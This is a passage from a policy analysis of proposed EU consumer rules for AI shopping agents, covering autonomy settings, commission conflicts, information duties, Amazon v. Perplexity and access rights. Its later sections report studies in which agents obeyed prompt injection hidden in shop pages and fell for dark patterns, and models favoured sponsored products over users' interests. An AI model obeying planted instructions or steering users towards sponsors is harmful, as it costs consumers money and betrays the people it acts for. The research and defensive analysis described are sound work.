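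Part of EDRi's objection does not apply to shopping agents. If a person does nothing, the addictive feature stays on under Article 17, but the agent has no authorisation to buy alone under Article 26, so the provider cannot profit from inaction in the same way. Setting limits is also a normal part of delegating a purchase. Someone who wants running shoes has to tell the agent the size and budget anyway, whereas cookie choices are unrelated to why most people visit a news website.

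Cookie banners are a more troubling comparison. EU law requires an active choice there too, yet many people click whatever makes the banner disappear. A consumer who wants to try a new agent could treat the three settings the same way. Even after choosing carefully, the consumer has to remember the setting, notice when it no longer suits them and find out what the agent has bought in the meantime.

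Legislators could make "confirm every contract" the default setting, or require the provider to send a notice after each unconfirmed purchase. They could also make permission to buy alone expire after a year unless the consumer renews it. CERRE's summary calls for proportionate rules that distinguish agents needing approval at every step from those that buy autonomously. The notice and the expiry date would affect only autonomous purchases.

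## What happens when the agent's provider is paid by a merchant

Article 26(4)(b) limits how much autonomy a consumer can give an agent. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation. According to Legal 500, the duty applies whichever autonomy setting the consumer chose. The recitals give sponsored suggestions and a merchant's preferences among products as examples.

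Suppose a consumer wants running shoes for at most €120 and has chosen "confirm none". The agent finds a pair for €95 at a shop that pays the provider a 5% commission, or €4.75. The agent may still search, compare and fill the basket, but before it places the order it must tell the consumer about the commission and wait for an answer. If the consumer is asleep and the offer ends at midnight, the agent misses it. It would not have to ask before buying an identical pair from a shop that pays the provider nothing.

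As Legal 500 describes the rule, it applies whether or not the money changed the agent's choice. The agent must ask the customer even if the €95 pair is the best one available. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because even the developer of a language model often cannot establish why the model chose one shoe over another. The drawback is that a provider must interrupt its customers just as often when commissions have no effect on its agent's choices.

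### Four ways to fund an agent

The Legal 500 article by two William Fry lawyers bases its rule on who pays the agent's provider. If consumers pay by subscription, the agent may buy without asking them, as long as it stays within their instructions. If merchants pay through commissions, affiliate fees or sponsored placements, the agent needs the consumer's approval for every contract that involves such a conflict of interest. The table applies the rule to these payment models and to a checkout fee, which the article does not discuss.

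| Source of the provider's income | Must the agent stop and ask? | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription paid by the consumer | No, unless the provider has some other interest in the sale | Clear |
| Affiliate commission on each sale | Yes | Mostly clear |
| Sponsored placement | Yes, if the agent proposes the sponsored product | Clear for that product, unclear for separate advertising |
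| The same checkout fee from every merchant | Possibly | Unclear |

Anthropic, an example of the subscription model, said in February 2026 that its assistant Claude would remain free of advertising and that its income came from business contracts and paid subscriptions. But a subscription does not exempt a provider that also earns money from merchants. Someone who pays €20 a month for an agent would still have to confirm a shoe purchase if the shop paid the provider a commission on it.

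A merchant pays an affiliate commission to whoever referred the buyer, usually as a percentage of the price and only if the sale goes through. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a 2% fee of this kind in a 2025 interview with the newsletter Stratechery. The agent's proposal earns the commission, so a provider would have a weak argument that the merchant pays for the completed sale and not "for proposing a contract". Accepting that argument would also exempt one of the most obvious conflicts of interest. The conflict remains even if all merchants pay the same percentage, because the provider earns more when the buyer chooses a more expensive product. At 5%, it earns €5.90 on a €118 pair and €4.75 on the €95 pair.

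The rule clearly applies to sponsored placement, where a merchant pays for its product to appear or rank higher, if the agent then proposes that product. Advertising next to the agent's answers is harder to classify. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, and said it labels them, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. If such an agent buys shoes from a brand that also advertises on the service, the brand has paid for the advertisement and not for the proposal, but the provider still has a reason to keep the brand happy. If that counts as a conflict of interest, a Google agent could rarely buy on its own, because Google earns most of its revenue from advertising and a great many merchants are its customers.

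The checkout fee is the hardest case. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy products inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product, it could consider whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. In March 2026, OpenAI let merchants use their own checkouts instead, though another provider could still adopt the original model.

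Suppose a provider charges merchants €1 per order. It earns the same from a €95 pair as from a €118 pair, so it has no reason to prefer the expensive one. It could also say the euro pays for handling the order. However, it earns nothing from shops that have not signed up, and nothing if the agent decides no pair is worth buying. An agent that searches the open web will always find shops that pay no fee, so "every merchant" in practice means every merchant with a contract.

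Legislators could borrow a distinction from the recitals of a 2019 EU directive that updated the UCPD and the CRD. The recitals separate payments for a higher ranking from payments for general services, such as listing fees, and treat a higher commission as an indirect payment for ranking if it leads to a better position. Under the same test, a uniform checkout fee would require confirmation only if paying it improved a merchant's chances of being chosen. ChatGPT's preference for merchants with Instant Checkout might have triggered that requirement.

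### A retailer's own assistant

*Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Walmart, Amazon and Target were all offering AI shopping tools, and large retailers were working towards automated purchases. A retailer's own assistant recommends products that the retailer profits from selling. If that profit is a conflict of interest, the assistant can never buy without the consumer's confirmation, and the "confirm none" setting that Article 26 requires it to offer would have no effect.

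The wording that Legal 500 reports, a conflict of interest "with the merchant concerned", fits badly when a merchant runs its own assistant. A shoe shop cannot have a conflict of interest with itself, and it does not pay itself for proposing a sale. On a literal reading, the rule would miss the provider with the largest stake in the purchase. But the recitals give a merchant's product preferences as an example, which suggests that the rule does cover a retailer's own assistant, since such preferences could obviously influence it.

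A narrower reading would make sense of both. The assistant would not have to ask merely because it sells the retailer's own goods, but it would have to ask when it favoured certain products for the retailer's benefit, such as an own-brand shoe with a higher profit margin. Anyone using a shoe shop's assistant knows that it sells the shop's shoes, but probably not which pair earns the shop most. Busch's paper for CERRE raises the problem that an agent run by a merchant may have an inherent incentive to steer purchases towards the merchant's own products, and that consumers may be unable to see this.

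The narrower reading also suits devices and services whose software has little to choose. A printer that reorders its manufacturer's ink always buys from a company with an interest in the sale, but its owner has already accepted that brand. In November 2025 Amazon let its assistant Rufus buy an item automatically once the price fell to a level the customer had set. The customer had picked the product and the price, so Amazon's interest in the sale could do little to affect the choice. Requiring the customer to confirm the purchase would remove most of the feature's value and add very little protection.

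Marketplaces are harder cases than ordinary shops. Amazon sells its own goods beside those of other merchants, charges those merchants a percentage of each sale and sells them advertising. If a customer asks its assistant for "good running shoes under €120", Amazon's income may depend on which seller the assistant picks. CERRE's summary treats agents built into marketplaces, independent agents and agents built into operating systems separately, with distinct concerns for each. Because the marketplace in this example is paid by merchants and also has its own goods to promote, a duty to confirm is easier to justify than for the printer.

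How legislators resolve this would also affect competition. If a retailer's profit never counted as a conflict, Amazon's assistant could buy shoes without asking the consumer, while an independent agent earning a 3% commission on the same pair would have to ask. Consumers who dislike interruptions would have a reason to use the retailer's assistant, even though the independent agent might compare more shops. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues for the opposite outcome, favouring "agent advocates" that serve users over agents that platforms control, which it warns could intensify existing concerns about platform power. The narrower reading would reduce the imbalance, though a retailer's assistant could still buy without asking whenever the retailer did not favour any of its own products over the others.

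### A duty of loyalty written for engineers

The William Fry lawyers call Article 26(4)(b) a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". Agency law has long imposed this duty on human agents, requiring them to put the interests of the person they act for before their own. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* gives the example of an estate agent, who cannot represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest.

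Software engineers can do little with an instruction to be loyal, but they can label every offer to show whether the merchant pays the provider, and program the agent to display a notice and wait whenever the merchant does. An authority could test this by having the agent buy from a merchant known to pay commission. A missing notice would prove a breach, but the test would not uncover payments the authority did not know about.

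Article 26(4)(b) covers only part of what loyalty usually means. A provider that has disclosed its commission may still let its agent propose the worse of two pairs of shoes. Greenwood's *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* gives the example of a man who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent puts those stated interests first when it compares the machines. Article 26(4)(b) does not require this, and it does not apply to an agent that earns nothing from merchants but chooses badly.

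Some American proposals would go further:

- Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, would make companies fiduciaries, a legal status that requires them to act in their users' best interests within the delegated task. It would include the company that trained the underlying model, whereas Article 26 binds the trader that offers the agent to consumers.
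- The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft bill, combines a duty of loyalty to the user with restrictions on making money from the user's data. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon and Google*, a platform's own agent would also owe consumers a duty of care, and agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions.

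A general duty of loyalty would cover more bad conduct than the EU's rule, including conflicts that nobody thought to list, but it would be harder to apply. A court would have to decide whether a €95 shoe with better reviews served Bob's interests better than an €80 shoe that arrived sooner, and providers would not know in advance how it would rule.

Much of the worry about agents' loyalty concerns secrecy. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), an American law journal article, warns that personal assistants could become "double agents" that claim to represent the user while covertly working for others. Mandatory disclosure would stop an honest provider from hiding this, but its agent could still work for others if the consumer clicked "yes".

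### What confirmation adds to existing disclosure rules

The UCPD, as updated in 2019, already bans traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. Services that let consumers search offers from different sellers must also explain the main parameters that determine the ranking, although a separate EU regulation covers general search engines. The CRD imposes a similar duty on online marketplaces and requires them to put the explanation in a section that consumers can easily reach from the offers.

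The rules on disclosing paid rankings work reasonably well for an agent that shows a shortlist, because the provider has to label a result if a shop has paid for first place. They work less well when the agent makes the purchase on its own. Only software reads the label then, and the consumer, who sees no list, has no reason to open a page about ranking parameters.

Mandatory confirmation closes this gap by placing the disclosure immediately before the contract and letting the consumer refuse the purchase. It also covers conflicts of interest other than payment for ranking, such as a provider owning shares in the shop. Because it overrides the autonomy setting, a provider could not obtain blanket permission for all sponsored purchases when the consumer installs the agent.

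Legal 500 does not report what the disclosure must contain. "We may earn a commission" gives the consumer less information than "this shop pays us €4.75 if you buy", and neither shows whether a cheaper pair exists. The DFA's rule for influencers is more specific. They would have to use the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" and repeat the disclosure for each communication, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

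In an experiment with search results, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) found that people clicked about a quarter fewer advertisements when the ads were labelled "Paid Advertisement" instead of "Sponsored Link". If agent providers could choose their own wording, they would have a reason to choose the mildest label.

### Whether AI assistants favour sponsors

Language models can favour sponsors when the company deploying them wants them to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested models in situations where the company's interests conflicted with the user's, and most models favoured the company in at least some of them. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases, and GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options in 94%. Newer models may behave differently, and the test does not show how often companies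 give their assistants such incentives.

A model that isn't instructed to favour sponsors may disfavour them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated online shop and found that a "sponsored" tag made them less likely to pick a product. Together, the two studies suggest that the provider's commercial decisions matter more than any built-in bias towards advertisers, which supports a rule aimed at the provider's income.

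*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much a chatbot can steer people toward sponsored products. In two experiments, 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine gave those books better positions, participants chose one 22.4% of the time, which is close to chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, they did so 61.2% of the time. Most participants did not notice the steering, and an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its effect.

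This result counts against a rule based on disclosure alone. But a book is a cheap and harmless purchase, and people might take more care over a €500 washing machine. The participants were also choosing with the chatbot from the start. Someone who has told an agent to buy on its own and then gets an unexpected question about a commission may pay more attention, at least the first few times.

Disclosing a human adviser's conflict of interest can make the advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested, on average, about $20 when their incentive was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to offset the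 increase, so disclosure left them worse off. A provider that discloses its commissions could likewise let them influence its agent more, on the grounds that its customers have been warned.

Disclosing a commission can also lead people to reject a good offer. In 2004, Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, tested disclosures of mortgage brokers' pay on more than 500 recent mortgage customers. A substantial number of those who saw the broker's pay chose a more expensive loan from a lender that did not have to disclose it. A consumer makes the same mistake by rejecting the €95 shoes because of a €4.75 commission and then paying €105 at a shop that pays no commission.

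None of these experiments tested a compulsory confirmation, which does more than a label because the purchase doesn't go through unless the consumer acts. A useful trial would have an agent propose sponsored products, only some of which were the best choice, and measure whether people could tell which. People would probably do better if the confirmation screen also showed the best comparable offer from a merchant that pays the provider nothing. If they saw the €95 pair beside the same shoes at €88, they would not need to work out how much a commission had influenced the agent.

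The rule might affect providers more than consumers. If people value an agent that buys without interrupting them, a provider that takes commissions has a less convenient product. It could waive the commission on autonomous purchases or charge a subscription instead. Either change would remove the conflict of interest even for people who never read disclosures, but some consumers who now use an agent for free could not afford a subscription.

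## What merchants must tell a buying agent, and whether they may refuse it

An agent that buys for its user still needs the price, the delivery date and the terms from the merchant. EU legislators wrote the CRD's rules on this information for a person who reads a page and presses an order button. An agent may instead read the information from a data feed and order by sending a message to the merchant's server. BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, called for an update to the current rules in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), partly because they assume that a human makes the decisions. It also wanted consumers to keep their existing rights, including access to pre-contractual information, even if merchants need to deliver that information differently when an AI makes the contract.

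### The duties under present law

The CRD lists about twenty things that a merchant must tell a consumer before an online sale, though some apply only to certain contracts. For a washing machine, they include its main characteristics, the merchant's name and address, the total price, the delivery date, the right of withdrawal and, because the machine is too big to post, the cost of returning it. The merchant must show the characteristics and the total price prominently just before the consumer orders. Osborne Clarke points out that the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 also requires merchants to explain the steps that lead to a contract. Under the same directive, they must provide a way to correct input errors and acknowledge the order electronically.

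The CRD gives merchants some flexibility in how they present the information, which must be in plain language and suit the means of communication. If a browser agent opens an ordinary shop page, a court would have little reason to find a breach, because the merchant has displayed everything a human visitor would see and often cannot tell that software is reading it. The merchant's position is weaker if its server sends offers to agents as structured data, because it then knows that no person is looking at a page.

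The order button, which the consumer uses to acknowledge the obligation to pay, causes more trouble. It must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the merchant gets this wrong, the contract does not bind the consumer.

The EU's Court of Justice applies the rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2*, a guest booked rooms at a German hotel through Booking.com and never arrived, and the hotel claimed €2,240 in cancellation fees (Wery, 2022). The court held that only the words on the button count, whatever the rest of the ordering process makes clear. In *Conny* (2024), it applied the rule to a website that recovers overpaid rent for tenants, even though the customer would owe a fee only if the claim succeeded.

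An instruction to an agent can resemble the tenant's order in *Conny* because the obligation to pay may depend on a later event. Someone who taps "buy when the price falls below €500" will owe money only if the price falls, so by the same reasoning that button might need the wording about payment. But the button is in the agent provider's app, and the CRD puts the duty to provide the wording on the merchant, who does not control the app's buttons. When the agent later presses the merchant's own button, the wording is correct but no person reads it.

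If a court accepted neither the agent's click nor the consumer's original instruction as an acknowledgement of the obligation to pay, the consumer could refuse to pay for a machine that matched the instruction exactly, even if the merchant's page was flawless. This risk supports Freshfields' suggestion to exempt automated contracts from the button requirement. Consumers would lose little protection if they had clearly accepted the obligation to pay when they authorised the agent.

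### What Article 27 would ease

Article 27 would relax information duties where both sides of a transaction are automated, according to Legal 500. The washing machine sale would qualify if an agent bought from software that could accept the order on its own. It would presumably not qualify if a shop employee approved each order, or if the agent only filled the basket and the consumer placed the order.

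This condition may bring nearly every purchase by an agent under Article 27, including one on a web page written for people. Most online shops accept orders without involving an employee, and their software arguably meets the definition of an automated system, with the merchant as its user. A narrower reading would confine Article 27 to sales in which two programs exchange structured data. That reading makes more sense, because a merchant with an ordinary page already displays the information and doesn't need relief.

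To rely on Article 27 safely, a merchant must also know that it is dealing with an agent, so agents would have to identify themselves. A browser agent can look like a person using the same browser, and a merchant that gave less information to a visitor who turned out to be human would break the ordinary rules.

Legal 500 does not list the duties that Article 27 would ease or explain how it would ease them. Article 27 could let merchants send the information in another form, send it later or leave it out, and these options would affect consumers differently. If the merchant sent everything to the agent as data, the consumer would lose nothing as long as the agent stored it and could display it. If the merchant explained the guarantee only after the order, the consumer would still have the explanation before the machine broke down. But if the merchant could leave out the return costs, the consumer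 might discover only after delivery that sending the machine back costs €60.

Consumers use pre-contractual information to decide whether to buy, and again after the purchase if something goes wrong. An agent can do much of the comparing and deciding, but a consumer who wants to return a product still needs the merchant's address, the deadline and the cost. There is a good case for letting merchants change how and when they provide this information, but a weak one for letting them omit it.

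Article 26 limits how much merchants could leave out. An agent can show its user the price and the merchant's identity before a confirmation only if it has received them, so merchants would presumably have to keep sending at least those details. The agent also needs the price and measurements to follow its user's instructions.

Legislators would have to coordinate Article 27 with the CRD's penalties as well. If a merchant does not explain the right of withdrawal, the consumer gets up to 12 extra months to use it. A merchant that does not tell the consumer who pays for a return must pay for it. If Article 27 allowed merchants to skip this information but left the penalties in place, a merchant could comply with the article and still have to take back a washing machine after a year.

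The accompanying directive on simplification, COM(2026) 1110, could affect the same duties. The European Commission describes its changes to the CRD as "targeted amendments". This description leaves unclear whether they include the order button or the list of pre-contractual information. If the directive shortened the list for all online sales, there would be fewer requirements for Article 27 to ease. But Article 27 does not depend on the directive, because a regulation takes precedence over the national laws that implement the CRD.

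### Protocols for selling to agents

Several companies have published protocols, or shared message formats, that let agents and shops do business without relying on a web page made for people:

- OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. The agent opens a checkout session, and the merchant's server replies with the items, delivery options, total price and links to its terms. The agent can change the order before it sends a request to complete the purchase, together with a payment token that stands in for the card details.
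- Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, records the consumer's permission in digitally signed "mandates". If the consumer is present, they sign a mandate for a specific basket. If not, they sign one in advance that sets conditions such as a maximum price.
- Google and the e-commerce company Shopify announced the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. A merchant publishes a list of the functions its shop supports, and agents use it to work out how to buy there. If a purchase needs the buyer's own input, the merchant can return a link that takes the buyer to its checkout.
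- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets an agent sign its requests so that a merchant can distinguish it from an unknown bot.

These protocols could solve some of the practical problems with Article 27. Signed requests would let the merchant know that it is dealing with an agent, and a signed mandate would be good evidence of what the consumer had authorised. The protocols would not settle the legal question of whether a mandate also counts as acknowledging the obligation to pay. A merchant could avoid that question by sending the consumer to its own checkout and order button, but then the agent would no longer be buying alone.

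### One sale, step by step

Suppose a shop sells the washing machine for €460 plus €25 for delivery. Its server deals directly with an agent whose user lets it spend up to €500 without asking. The table compares the merchant's main duties at each step under current law and the proposal.

| Step | What the systems send | Present law | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent sends the size, budget and delivery date; the shop returns matching machines and prices | The UCPD bans misleading information and omissions | The DFA keeps this ban |
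| Offer | The shop sends the total of €485, the delivery date and its terms | The merchant must give the consumer all the pre-contractual information | Article 27 would ease this duty, but it is unclear how far |
| Order | The agent sends a request to complete the purchase and a payment token | The consumer must acknowledge the obligation to pay; it is unclear whether the agent can do so | Still unclear, unless Article 27 also covers the acknowledgement |
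| Confirmation | The shop sends an order number to the agent and an email to the consumer | The merchant must acknowledge the order and confirm the contract on a durable medium, at the latest on delivery | It is unclear whether Article 27 affects the confirmation |
| Withdrawal | The consumer or the agent tells the shop that the consumer is withdrawing | The consumer has 14 days from delivery | The consumer keeps this right |

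The agent in the example does not ask before buying, so the consumer may first learn of the purchase from the emailed confirmation. Relaxing the duty to send that email would therefore do more harm than relaxing any of the merchant's earlier duties. The link to the merchant's terms that the protocols provide does not replace the email, because a link is not a durable medium.

A smaller practical problem is that a shop that sells only through a data connection may have no page for the withdrawal button. It could include a withdrawal link in the confirmation email or accept a withdrawal message from the agent.

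### Amazon v. Perplexity

A merchant may prefer not to sell to agents. Agents do not look at advertisements or buy on impulse, and they may place orders that their users later dispute. A large shop may also want customers to use its own assistant. The best-known legal dispute about this is Amazon's case against Perplexity in the United States.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of using its Comet browser and the built-in agent to covertly enter customers' private accounts and place orders for them. In March 2026 a federal district court in California issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using its agents on Amazon's site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August.

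The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, so the appeals court concentrated on who had accessed Amazon's computers. That depended on how Comet works, which 杨 (2026) describes in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, an article in a Chinese science and technology newspaper. The assistant runs in the browser on the user's own computer and takes screenshots of what the user sees. It sends them to Perplexity's servers with the user's instruction, and the servers send back directions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court found that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim under the Act.

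The court also considered the public interest, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The reasoning may not protect agents that run on a remote computer. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, the agent used a remote browser, so OpenAI's systems contacted the shop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures had broken the same law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given it permission. A remote agent resembles Power Ventures more than Comet does. This is an odd result for consumers, who may not know or care where their agent's browser runs.

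The ruling in which Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, came before any trial and concerned only one type of agent and Amazon's chances under computer hacking law. The court did not order Amazon to serve Comet. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, drew a broader conclusion than the ruling supports, that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. A merchant that cannot get an injunction may still try to detect agents, show them a test that only humans can easily pass, or close the accounts of customers who use them.

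Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The decision settled the injunction but not the lawsuit.

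### Whether agents have a right of access in the EU

The DFA appears not to give agents a right to enter a shop or to require merchants to accept their orders, since Legal 500's summary of Articles 26 and 27 includes neither provision. The fitness check had discussed a right for consumers to use a digital assistant, which would have been a natural basis for both. Without that right, shops could refuse to deal with a consumer's agent even if the consumer had detailed control over its settings. According to 杨, no country yet has specific rules on which platforms may block agents, or on what grounds.

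EU law generally lets merchants choose their customers, within limits such as the bans on discrimination by sex, ethnic origin or nationality. They can also ban automated tools in their terms. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price comparison site had collected flight data from Ryanair's website although the airline's terms forbade it. The Court of Justice held that when EU database law does not protect a database, it also does not stop the owner from restricting the database's use by contract. A consumer could still challenge a ban on agents under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, but would have to prove that it created a significant imbalance between the parties, contrary to good faith.

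A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right when the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. According to its recitals, access should not lead to criminal liability solely because it breaks a website's terms. An agent that ignores a ban in those terms is therefore safer legally than one that disguises itself to evade a technical block. European courts would also have to decide whether the user or the provider had accessed the system.

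Competition law offers more to an agent provider if the merchant dominates its market. A dominant company may have to give others access to something they cannot do without, but courts rarely order this. The Court of Justice took a less demanding approach in *Android Auto* (2025), where Google had refused to make an electric car charging app work with its in-car system. The court held that such a refusal could be an abuse even if the app could survive without access, because Google had developed the system for other companies to use. Perplexity could argue that Amazon likewise built its marketplace for other companies. Amazon would answer that it built the marketplace for sellers, not for rival shopping assistants. The argument would not help against an ordinary shoe shop, because the shop does not dominate its market.

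The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give users, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the data those users provide or generate there. An agent could use this right to check its user's order history and find out which washing machine they bought last time, but not to order a new one.

A merchant might charge agents more instead of blocking them. EU law does not generally require merchants to offer everyone the same price. They must tell consumers if they have personalised a price through automated decision-making, but a flat €5 surcharge on every order from an agent would probably not count as personalised. The DFA would add little. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 13 would ban personalised pricing based on profiling only if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable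 certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The surcharge would have to appear in the total price, so an agent that compares totals could buy elsewhere.

Merchants sometimes have good reasons to restrict automated buying. The UCPD already bans traders from reselling event tickets they bought by using bots to get around purchase limits. A shop with 50 discounted washing machines might reasonably stop agents from buying them all within a second. It would have less reason to refuse an agent buying one machine for an identified customer.

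If legislators wanted a right of access, they could use EU payment law as a model. Under the Payment Services Directive of 2015, banks must let licensed companies start payments from a customer's online account if the customer agrees, even if the bank has no contract with the company. The bank may refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised access or fraud, and must report the refusal to the authorities. A similar rule for shops could require agents to identify themselves and allow merchants to refuse those that caused fraud or overloaded their systems. But banking involves a small number of licensed, supervised companies, whereas anyone can run a shopping agent and the merchant may be a shop with two employees. Legislators could start with the largest marketplaces, where a refusal affects the most consumers and which can most easily afford to comply.

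## When a merchant misleads or manipulates the agent

A merchant that sells to agents has a reason to influence their choices. To influence people, it can use photographs, discounts and warnings about low stock. A language model processes the same page differently and may also read text that no human visitor sees. Experiments show that sellers can change agents' choices by both honest and dishonest means. It is less certain whether EU law treats deceiving an agent as deceiving its user.

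### What influences an agent's choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock shop. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four, and the agents were asked to put one in the basket. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, including washing machines. Every version shuffled the positions, slightly changed the prices and ratings, and attached badges at random, so the researchers could measure the effect of each change separately.

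The researchers then fitted a standard economic model of choice. It gives each product a score, U, that adds up the effects of its price, rating, number of reviews, position and badges. The probability that the agent picks product j is

exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to the score, multiplying the odds of a purchase by about 2.9. The table shows how three changes affect a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The scarcity figure for Gemini is calculated from the study's coefficients.

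| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Only X remaining" notice | No clear effect | No clear effect | 7.3% |

Position also had a large effect. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its share about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias remained when they received a ranked list of data instead of a page, so selling through data protocols would not remove it.

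Agents made mistakes even when nobody was trying to influence them. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. But all three models almost always kept to any budget, colour or brand the user specified, so a seller's influence seems greatest where the user has left the choice open.

In another experiment, a second AI model rewrote one product's description to make it more attractive to the agent, with instructions not to invent features. Allouah and colleagues compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. The new description had no clear effect in three quarters of the cases, but some of the other effects were large. A mousepad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1, and a phone cover's rose by 23.6 with Gemini.

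The mock shop had no detailed product pages, and the instructions were vague. Providers have since replaced these models, so the particular biases may have changed. Even during the study, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A merchant or an authority therefore cannot assume that an agent's behaviour will stay the same from one month to the next.

### Manipulative pages and hidden instructions

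*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks, 100 of them from real websites. Each task included a deceptive design meant to push the user towards an unwanted outcome. The designs worked on agents in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves. Warning the agent or adding a second model to guard it did not reliably help.

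Ersoy and colleagues (2025) found a lower rate in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*. They tested six agents with three language models, and a single deceptive design worked 41% of the time on average. The two studies used different websites and agents. Both deliberately filled their pages with traps, so neither rate measures how often an agent would be caught in an ordinary shop.

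Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested AI agents acting for both buyers and sellers. In its main experiments, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents on tasks such as ordering food or hiring a contractor. Some businesses invented credentials or popularity. Others used prompt injection, which is text written so that a model mistakes it for an instruction to follow. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest injections. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. The customer agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. Customers can therefore get a worse deal even when the business hasn't deceived anyone.

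Prompt injection is possible on ordinary web pages too. In December 2024 the *Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search function on a fake product page for a camera. ChatGPT assessed the camera favourably when the page contained hidden instructions to do so, even though the page also carried negative reviews. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies, that instructed AI assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses, and they had placed the prompts behind buttons for summarising a page.

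Developers have improved their defences against prompt injection. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded about 1% of the time in its tests, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. OpenAI wrote the following month that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. But an agent that ignores every hidden instruction can still act on a false statement, because it cannot check, for example, whether a shop really has only two washing machines left. Consumer law is most useful against this kind of deception, since no improvement to the model can fully prevent it.

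### The bans that could apply

Article 10(1) of the proposal would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the wording resembles a rule in the Digital Services Act, but that rule applies only to online platforms.

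Some of what an agent reads may not belong to an interface. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the DFA uses a similar definition, a server that exchanges messages with agents could count as an interface. A price list that a shop uploads to someone else's service is harder to include because it is data rather than software. The rules on misleading practices would still apply to the list, since they do not depend on an interface.

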